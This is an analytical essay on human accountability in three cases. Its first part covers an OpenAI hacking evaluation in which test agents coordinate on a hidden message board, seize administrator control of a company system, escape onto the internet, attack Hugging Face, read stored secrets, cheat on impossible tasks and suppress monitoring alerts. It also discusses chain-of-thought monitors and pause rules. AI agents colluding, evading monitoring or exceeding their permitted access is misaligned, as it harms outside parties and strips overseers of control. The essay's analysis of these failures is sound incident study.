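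A pause in May might have achieved more than one in July. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was open. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced improvised collaboration of this kind, and it thinks this probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board. Stopping the training early would have left less time for it to reinforce this behaviour. However, OpenAI found similar behaviour in the training of some of its other models, so this one might have learned it anyway.

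A month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. On-call responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the responders advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

Who decided to let the run continue depends on what "advised" means here. If the responders could have stopped the run themselves, they had the authority and much of the knowledge, and they chose to let it continue. If they could only make a recommendation, the decision belonged to whoever received it, and OpenAI does not identify that person or say that there was one. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before, since OpenAI describes its staff finding evidence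 of this only in July.

It is also uncertain whether a refusal on 27 June would have protected Hugging Face. The agents that attacked it came from runs that OpenAI started on or after 7 July, so ending one run in June would not have prevented the attack unless it had also led somebody to ask whether the next tests should go ahead. That is plausible, since anyone who stops a test normally has to explain why, and the explanation would have included the message board. But it is a guess about what several other people would have done.

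### The restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the software store and it stopped working. Responders investigating the next day found unauthorised accounts and programs, and evidence showing that the intruders had administrator control. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had a rebuilt version running, with the known weaknesses blocked. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), agents were back on the internet.

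The restart is the decision in the chain with the clearest causal link to the harm. If OpenAI had kept the tests switched off that week, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running. Nothing in the report suggests that the tests had to resume within two days of the repairs, so there was also time to think. Whoever approved the restart was in much the same position as the head of fraud operations at the painter's bank, who decided whether to run a system after it had shown its faults.

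OpenAI writes only that the tests "resumed". It does not say who approved this or whether anybody had to. The tests may have restarted automatically once the store was working. In that case nobody decided to resume them, and the investigator should look for the person who designed a process that didn't require a decision.

OpenAI says that when it made its repairs, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response." The communication mattered because an agent that found a way out could share it with the others. A manager who knew only about the technical flaw could have believed that fixing it would solve the problem.

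This excuse has some merit. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so the leaders had no earlier case to learn from. The takeover of the store also looked like an ordinary security problem with an ordinary fix. OpenAI adds that this kind of behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

The excuse is still weak, because OpenAI's own responders had identified the message board eight days before the outage was investigated, and the leaders were responsible for the process that should have brought that finding to them. Thompson would probably not excuse ignorance of this kind. These tests measured how well agents could hack with safeguards removed, and the agents had just seized control of one of the company's own systems. OpenAI does not say that its leaders were unaware of the takeover.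 A leader who knew about it had good reason to ask, before restarting the tests, what else the agents had been doing.

The restart may have been a responsibility vacuum, in which different people had the authority and the understanding. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, and the leaders presumably had authority over the restart. But if one of those responders also had a say in resuming the tests, there was no vacuum, and that person made a bad judgement. The published account is consistent with both possibilities.

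### From the attack to the shutdown

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. No one at OpenAI knew about the attack, so no one there made any decision about it. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face's staff spotted the intruders and shut them out without help, days before OpenAI realised its tests were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected.

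A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents were already moving through the company's internal systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created an administrator account. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and realised that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

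The shutdown shows that by 19 July somebody at OpenAI could stop a test and keep it stopped, though not quickly. OpenAI did not block all new ExploitGym runs until 20 July. It reported that the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI says it is now building tools to halt tests across the whole company "quickly and conclusively". An employee who tried to stop everything in June might therefore have struggled even with full permission.

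People made some of the most important decisions when they designed the tests, so these decisions do not appear in the timeline. OpenAI had removed the safeguards it puts on its public models in order to measure what the model could do. That is a sensible way to find out how dangerous a model is. But OpenAI also ran the tests without the monitors that read an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), which at the time mainly covered coding work inside the company. Reading the agents' reasoning would not have interfered with the measurement, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

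Another design decision was the choice of tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and the test's creators say that some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible ones might have prevented much of the cheating. But impossible tasks are not always easy to identify, so whoever chose the tasks knew less than the people who later received the alerts.

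### "Could have" and "should have"

In its report, OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, it wrote "should have" instead. "Should have" is the more useful admission for working out who is accountable, because it implies that a person or a procedure fell short of a standard, while "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible.

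The appeal to hindsight is fair for some of the signals, because warnings are easier to pick out once the attack is known. Agents being tested on hacking might scan a network every day, so to judge the responders of 27 June, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they had handled that month and how many had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI doesn't give these figures. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for the late-May observation, when the team saw agents doing something the rules already forbade, and weaker still for the restart, which followed a confirmed takeover.

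OpenAI names none of the people involved, and it has a good reason not to. Newspapers could easily have turned a named on-call engineer into a moral crumple zone, even if the engineer had no power to stop a test. But OpenAI could have said, without naming anyone, which role could stop a run in June, which role received the responders' advice, and which role approved the restart. Without those facts, nobody outside the company can check whether any particular person had the power to refuse. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it may publish more.

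### Making a stop the default

OpenAI's new procedure for alerts is more specific than its account of the old one. The company is extending its chain-of-thought monitors to research tests and connecting them to a system intended to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and those people can end the experiment. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

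Under the new rule, a test pauses after an alarm unless somebody can show that the alarm is false, whereas in June it continued unless somebody decided that it had to stop. The responders of 27 June could not have shown that the alarm was false, because they knew it was real. They had concluded that agents were using a message board and that this was tolerable. Under the new rule, responders can't keep a test running for that kind of reason.

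Under the rule, if staff had taken the full 30 minutes to receive the 12:03 alert on 19 July and another 30 minutes to assess it, they would have paused the tests by 13:03 instead of 17:37. If that pause had taken effect immediately and completely, it would probably have prevented the agents from reading the 956 secrets at 14:43. This is only an illustration, because the actual alert came from a security tool rather than a chain-of-thought monitor.

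The rule should also make refusal easier for an individual. Someone who halts an expensive experiment on their own judgement may have to defend that choice to colleagues who wanted the results. Under the rule, they can say the half hour ran out, which makes refusal a more realistic alternative in Thompson's sense.

If nobody answers an alert, there is no one to stop the test. OpenAI says it is working on a system that would end a test automatically when staff do not respond within a short period. The test would then stop even if an engineer slept through the alert. If the automatic stop failed because somebody had turned it off or set it to wait too long, that person would be the obvious one to question.

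OpenAI does not explain what happens to a team that ignores the rule. The rule gives the same duty to three teams, and each might wait for another to act. If most alerts turn out to be false, people may learn to dismiss them quickly, as the bank's reviewer learned to click "approve". The rule also depends on the alert getting through. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had discovered that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI disclosed this in early October, and the state's attorney general cites the disclosure.

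The 30-minute rule would not have prevented the restart of 7 July either, because it covers pausing a test, not resuming one. OpenAI plans to address this by clarifying its decision rights, the written rules on who may approve, pause or end an activity. A new protocol is meant to cover pausing and ending tests, isolating systems, notifying affected outsiders and approving restoration. Rules on approving restoration would fill the most serious gap in the July record. In the technical report this is a promise, made under the oversight of the company's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. Its value will depend on whether the person who may approve a restart is also told what the responders know.

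### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents behaved. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days in July and August. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

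They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. According to their account, more than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message on the evening of 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face's servers began early on 11 July. Someone at OpenAI watching the board would have had more than two days to stop the tests before the attack.

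The terms of the investigation kept it away from the human decisions. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which concerned:

- the models involved
- the instructions they received
- what the agents did
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

Everything else was out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI investigated. The period in scope was 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warning and the five and a half hours on 19 July. The alert of 27 June and the restart fell within that period, but none of the seven questions covered what staff did about them.

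A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and the researchers do not know why. The runs may have reached a limit, or somebody may have ended them. If somebody did, it would be useful to know what that person had seen.

Critics objected to these terms as soon as the report appeared. They thought three people and six days were too few for an incident of this size, and that OpenAI should not have been able to narrow the questions. The researchers could not run the model that had done most of the damage. They also had so much material that they relied on AI to read it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It could also decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident, so some critics said nobody should call the investigation independent.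 One compared it unfavourably with the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of air crashes in the United States, which do not need an airline's permission.

Wijk and colleagues had addressed much of this in the report. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They accepted no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

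The METR researchers are unusually frank about their independence. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in. They write that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. This is a reasonable defence of their findings about the agents, but it does not answer the complaint about scope, because careful work on seven questions about agents could not reveal who approved the restart. The analysis of the Comair crash, by contrast, went as far up as the officials who set staffing for the control tower.

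### California's lawsuit and other official action

In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General announced that a coalition of states was demanding transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the number of states at 15. Alabama then issued a subpoena over what it called a complete lack of oversight. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names the company's chief executive in its title. A chief executive has plenty of authority, but OpenAI's report does not show what Altman knew before 19 July.

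California went further and sued on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI decided to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. For Bonta, then, the decision that matters is how to run the tests, which OpenAI made well before the alert of 27 June. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the July attack is much harder to describe as a surprise, although the number alone does not show how many of the incidents came before the attack or how serious they were.

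The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists "Does 1–100", a customary placeholder for defendants the state may identify later. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is a harm to the public at large. Both claims allow it to pursue the company without first finding an employee who could have said no. Although Bonta has so far sued only organisations, he told reporters that new technology "doesn't mean the people behind it are above the law", according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

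The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Which of the two happened may not matter to the state's case against the company, but it matters a great deal when judging an individual's responsibility. Someone who ignored a sign knew about it, while someone who missed it may have lacked the time or information to see it.

The state's account of the discovery also conflicts with OpenAI's. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. The order of events affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for its monitoring.

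Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that he is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court also counted misleading statements to customers separately. Court-ordered changes to testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

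OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Boone also quotes him as saying OpenAI takes the problem seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. His first point may be true, but it doesn't affect whether someone at OpenAI should have refused to resume the tests on 7 July.

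These are allegations, and no ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. The state says that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, including about who received the responders' advice in June and who approved the restart.

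## OpenAI's decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

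The shooter killed eight people and then herself. She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, and an education assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at the town's secondary school. Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) includes her in its count of nine dead. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports 27 injured, while NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports around two dozen. Only two of the injured had gunshot wounds.

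Somebody at OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack by keeping a test switched off. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the company did shut off the account, but that was not enough. Preventing the shooting, if that was possible at all, would have required somebody to call the police.

### What the reviewers saw

The Wall Street Journal first reported the discussion inside OpenAI, and most later accounts rely on its article. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises it. Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. When users express an intention to harm others, OpenAI's system passes the conversation to human reviewers, who can contact the police if there is an immediate risk of serious physical harm. Some employees thought the messages might point to real violence and urged senior managers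 to alert the police.

A company spokeswoman told the Journal that the conversations did not meet the standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". According to The Next Web, the worried employees had seen signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is almost the same wording. They apparently thought the conversations met OpenAI's standard and were not asking for an exception, but somebody else disagreed.

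Outsiders cannot judge who was right without reading the conversations. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the chat records to stay sealed. One lawsuit alleges that the company's system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". Even if it did, an automated label does not show whether she was planning an attack or making up a story about one.

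After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it learned of only after the shooting. Futurism reports that the plaintiffs allege she had followed the company's own instructions for coming back after a ban. Banning her without referring her to the police also ended the only conversations the reviewers knew about. If she later wrote something more specific, they could have caught it only by noticing the new account. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge, confirmed to the Vancouver Sun that OpenAI contacted it after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*).

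### The old threshold and the new one

The rule required a threat to be both "credible" and "imminent". A threat can be credible because the person seems to mean it, without being imminent. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people", which would meet the first requirement but not necessarily the second. The shooting came eight months later. A manager could therefore have applied the rule correctly in June 2025 and still left a dangerous person unreported. In that case, the main fault would lie in the rule.

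OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. The Next Web describes a letter to Canadian ministers from Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy. A user no longer has to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence before OpenAI will consider a referral. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess cases, and the company has a direct contact at the RCMP. O'Leary wrote that under the new policy OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's conversations to the police.

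The general standard has changed less than the letter suggests. In a blog post in late April 2026, OpenAI still said that it notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The change seems to be in how much evidence reviewers need before they treat a risk as imminent. Someone who has named a target, a weapon and a time has nearly finished planning, and a person can be dangerous well before that.

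O'Leary's letter adds whoever set the old threshold to the decision chain. Like the head of fraud operations at the painter's bank, that person made a general decision without knowing whom it would affect, and presumably had time to think about it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the case now, but that was easy to say when everybody knew how it had ended. A fairer test would be to mix the June 2025 conversations with others and give them to reviewers who did not know what happened next.

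The new rules are also voluntary, so OpenAI can reverse them, and The Next Web points out that its leaders could still overrule a recommendation. In April 2026 Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they find. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for one national threshold for reporting (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). A legal duty to report would make it harder for a manager to reject a referral on commercial grounds, but someone at the company would still have to decide which conversations met the threshold.

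### The privacy case for a high threshold

OpenAI has defended its decision partly on privacy grounds. This is a serious argument, because people use chatbots to write crime fiction, to vent and to describe thoughts they will never act on. Very few people who write about violence go on to kill anyone.

Suppose reviewers look at 5,000 flagged accounts a year, and five belong to people who will attack somebody. A strict rule refers 50 accounts to the police, including two of the five attackers. A looser rule refers 1,000, including four of the five. The looser rule gives the police two more attackers, along with 948 more people who would have hurt nobody. These numbers are invented, but attackers are so rare that any loose rule will refer many harmless people for each additional attacker.

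A visit from armed police can be frightening, and for somebody in a mental health crisis it can be dangerous. People who hear about such visits may stop confiding in chatbots, including people a chatbot could have directed to help. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. The police would also have less time for each referral if they received more of them.

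This is a good argument against referring every alarming conversation to the police, but a weaker one against referring this one. About a dozen employees had discussed the account, and some had concluded that it pointed to real violence. Sending the conversations to the police would still have been a serious intrusion, but it would have affected one person rather than the 948 in the example. OpenAI also had more alternatives, in Thompson's terms, than a ban or a call to the police. It could have consulted an outside specialist in threat assessment before deciding, much as it now uses behavioural experts.

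### Who made the decision

Reports differ on who made the final decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and "ultimately decided not to". The Decoder attributes the decision to management, and The Next Web says that leaders overruled their staff. All three drew on the Journal's reporting, so the agreement between The Decoder and The Next Web adds little evidence that leaders made the decision. OpenAI's own defence is stronger evidence. According to Futurism, the company has argued that its leaders, unlike the concerned safety staff, did not think the conversations pointed to an imminent threat. In his April 2026 letter of apology to the town, Sam Altman wrote only that "we did not alert law enforcement".

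Associated Press (2026) reported that the parents of a critically wounded girl brought a civil suit in March. Seven more suits followed in April in a federal court in San Francisco. The April plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders stayed silent because a report to the police would have revealed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT. They say that disclosure could have endangered a stock market flotation worth nearly $1 trillion.

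On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed 30 more suits. Their central new allegation is that OpenAI's global affairs team rejected the investigators' recommendation (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Chris Lehane, a political strategist, leads the team, which handles public relations and public policy. One complaint alleges that Lehane or somebody under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. It alleges this "on information and belief", the usual legal wording for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand. The complaint doesn't specify whether Lehane or somebody under him decided, which also suggests that the plaintiffs do not yet know. Altman is a defendant in these suits, but Lehane is not.

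Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon said that they and the legal department report to Kwon himself, and he denied that political or public relations considerations played a part. In the statements quoted by Bond and Claims Journal (2026), he does not say who made the decision or whether Altman knew. The reporting line in September 2026 does not establish that Kwon made the decision himself or took part in the discussion in June 2025.

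British Columbia then brought its own suit on 21 September, also in California, according to AFP's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that this allegation is based on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The allegation may be true, but it does not independently confirm the newspaper's story. Sworn testimony from the same employees would be much stronger evidence.

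British Columbia is suing OpenAI for money for the town's recovery and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's attorney general had said in July that the province would go after the company's "decision-makers", according to Lee's *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*. Lee, a lawyer, warns that the legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

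### Recommending and deciding

The employees who wanted to call the police knew about the case but could only recommend a referral, not make one. Like the bank analyst who knew about the agent's errors but could not delay its launch, they lacked the authority to act on what they knew. On most accounts, they did what their job allowed. An investigator should then look for the person who received their recommendation and rejected it.

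The Decoder complicates this by reporting that reviewers can bring in the police when the risk is immediate. If these employees could have sent a referral without approval, the decision was partly theirs, and they gave it up by taking it to their managers. If managers had to agree that the risk was immediate, the reviewers had little power to act on their own. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing who could send a referral in June 2025 and whose approval they needed.

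| Who | Could they have sent a referral? | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who urged a referral | Perhaps only with a manager's approval | The conversations |
| Whoever rejected the recommendation | Yes | That staff saw a danger, though perhaps not the conversations in full |
| Whoever set the threshold | Not in this case, but they could have made the rule looser | Nothing about this user |

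The person who rejected the recommendation has less of an excuse than the leaders who, by OpenAI's account, missed the significance of its test agents' message board. The Journal reported that employees in this case took their concerns directly to senior management. A manager who had read only a summary could have asked for the conversations before deciding.

Managers can have good reasons to overrule staff. Somebody has to treat similar cases alike, and people who have spent days reading about gun violence may overestimate the danger. But a manager who overrules them should be able to explain why. "She had named no target" would be open to criticism, but it would at least concern the threat. The plaintiffs allege that the real reason was concern for OpenAI's reputation, a reason that would be much harder to defend.

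One of the employees could presumably have called the RCMP anyway. That would have meant disclosing a customer's private conversations against the company's decision, and probably losing a career. The method counts only actions that people had the authority to take, so it would assign the employees no blame for staying within their role. Holding them more responsible than colleagues who never raised a concern would also be strange.

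Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the case showed the danger of "centralizing authority over safety" at such a company. He favours laws that make reporting compulsory. Marple is a harsh critic of his former employer, and his account of working there doesn't show who made this decision in June 2025. But his point about structure doesn't depend on that account. If every referral needs approval from somebody who also has to protect the business, the people who know most about a threat can't report it on their own judgement.

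### When the harm comes from doing nothing

Under the principle, the accountable person is the one who could have said no. In this case, the victims object that somebody did say no, to employees who wanted to refer the matter to the police. Applying the principle literally would therefore mean looking for the wrong kind of decision.

An investigator does better to look for who had the power to act. A person had that power if they had the authority to refer the case to the police, they had enough knowledge and time to judge whether a referral was needed, and a referral had a reasonable prospect of helping. Thompson's causal criterion already includes omissions, so this is a smaller change than it sounds.

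Omissions make the chain of accountable people harder to limit. Only someone whose agreement a plan needs can refuse it, but almost anyone who knew about a danger could have warned the police. Kiener's condition that a person must have had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm helps narrow the list. OpenAI had at least partly accepted such an obligation, because it scanned conversations for threats and had a policy of reporting the worst of them. But if scanning for threats makes a company answerable for them, its safest legal course might be to stop scanning. A law requiring companies to both scan for threats and report them would remove that incentive, but would further reduce privacy.

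The order of the search also causes a problem. An investigator working backward from the shooting would probably find someone outside OpenAI who could have called the police. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged James Bryant, a man in Washington state, with conspiracy to murder in a foreign country. They allege that he discussed the attack with Van Rootselaar for months, at one point tried to talk her out of it, and then agreed to broadcast it. If that is true, he knew far more than anyone at OpenAI and needed nobody's permission to call the police. Under the principle, the search would end with him. He may well be more to blame, but finding him does not excuse whoever rejected the referral eight months before the shooting.

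Besides faulting OpenAI for not calling the police, the victims' lawyers argue that ChatGPT itself was defective, because OpenAI built the model GPT-4o to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". On this theory, the decision that matters is the release of the model, which somebody could have refused to approve. Goldman rejects the idea that chatbots are defective products and regards the dispute as one about free speech. According to McIntyre, OpenAI has made a similar argument in court, saying that "conversations with AI" deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. That defence seems better suited to claims about what ChatGPT wrote than to claims about OpenAI's decision not to call the police.

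### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

Unlike a refusal at the painter's bank, a referral to the police would have prevented the shooting only if the police had then acted effectively. The but-for test therefore requires guessing what people outside OpenAI would have done.

The police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home several times over her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, weeks or months before OpenAI flagged the account. Doctors had treated her in hospital. Police had seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. None of this prevented the shooting, which is a reason to doubt that a report from OpenAI would have. But the last visit concerned self-harm, among other things, and learning of her conversations about shooting other people might have changed how the police saw her.

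A referral might have mattered most when the police were deciding whether to return the guns. A relative said the police returned them about a month before the attack, when a report from OpenAI could have been on file for half a year. It is less clear whether she used one of the returned guns. In February 2026, the police said they had never seized the main weapon found at the school. In October, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026), an FBI complaint listed, among the guns she may have used, an SKS rifle that the RCMP had once confiscated. Bryant told officers that she had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's safe. If the police had kept the rifle, she might have taken another gun, but she would have had fewer to choose from.

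The case for a referral is weaker because there may have been no definite plan for the police to discover in June 2025. According to the FBI's complaint, the shooter and Bryant discussed the preparations from November 2025, and she told him in January 2026 that she was considering attacking her old school instead of a shopping mall.

The evidence suggests that a referral would have had some chance of preventing the attack, but nobody can say with confidence how large. This uncertainty matters more for deciding in court whether OpenAI caused the deaths than for judging the person who rejected the recommendation. How much someone is to blame depends on what they could have expected beforehand, and in June 2025 nobody at OpenAI had grounds to assume that the police would do nothing.

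OpenAI has made causation part of its defence. It wants the cases moved to Canada because the police officers, mental health workers and school officials are there, beyond the reach of a Californian court's subpoenas (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). By 18 September, the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Eby blames the company for the September suits, saying it walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

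In November OpenAI again asked the judge to throw out the suits, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Its argument about location is reasonable with regard to the police. But OpenAI's own employees and executives are the people who can explain why it did not call the police, and a trial in British Columbia would need their testimony too.

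## The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash, and drivers since

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. She was streaming a television show on her phone. The person closest to the harm was obvious from the start, unlike in the two OpenAI cases, where nobody outside the company can say for certain who made the important decisions. Vasquez is the only person prosecutors charged.

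The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not assign blame. Its investigators had the car's data, video of the driver and her phone records. Unlike the outside investigators at OpenAI, they also examined how managers ran the tests.

### The last six seconds

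| Seconds before impact | The car's software* | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
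| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movements and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its drivers to expect them and drivers told investigators that they met them routinely.

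The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 0.71 g, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. It then held off braking for one second without alerting the driver. During that second, the software could check for a false alarm or the driver could take over. If the hardest permitted braking could still prevent a crash after that, the car braked. If not, it only slowed gently and sounded an alert.

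Uber adopted the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently, which was a real danger. Removing the delay would probably not have prevented this collision. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph if the brakes had reached 0.71 g as soon as the software recognised the emergency. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have slowed less than this.

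Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but track tests by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down significantly. After the crash, Uber solved these problems by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo to run both systems together.

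### Who could have refused

| Decision | Who could have refused | Would a refusal have saved Herzberg? |
|---|---|---|
| 2015: Arizona allows tests without an application | The governor | Uncertain |
| Uber switches off Volvo's emergency braking | Whoever approved the design | Probably |
| Uber delays its own emergency braking | Whoever approved the design | Probably not, but the impact might have been slower |
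| Autumn 2017: Uber cuts two operators per car to one | Whoever approved the cut | Probably |
| Uber rarely checks video of its drivers | Supervisors and their managers | Possibly |
| 18 March 2018: the driver streams a show | Vasquez | Very probably |

Before Uber cut the second operator, that employee sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for this task, which let the company put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people, so Uber could realistically have kept the second operator. That person might also have been looking at a screen when Herzberg stepped out, but Vasquez would probably not have streamed a show with a colleague sitting next to her.

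A camera filmed the driver on every trip. Supervisors seldom looked at the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its managers therefore knew, months before the crash, that some drivers were not watching the road. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage, and Uber had given her a reward for her performance in late 2017.

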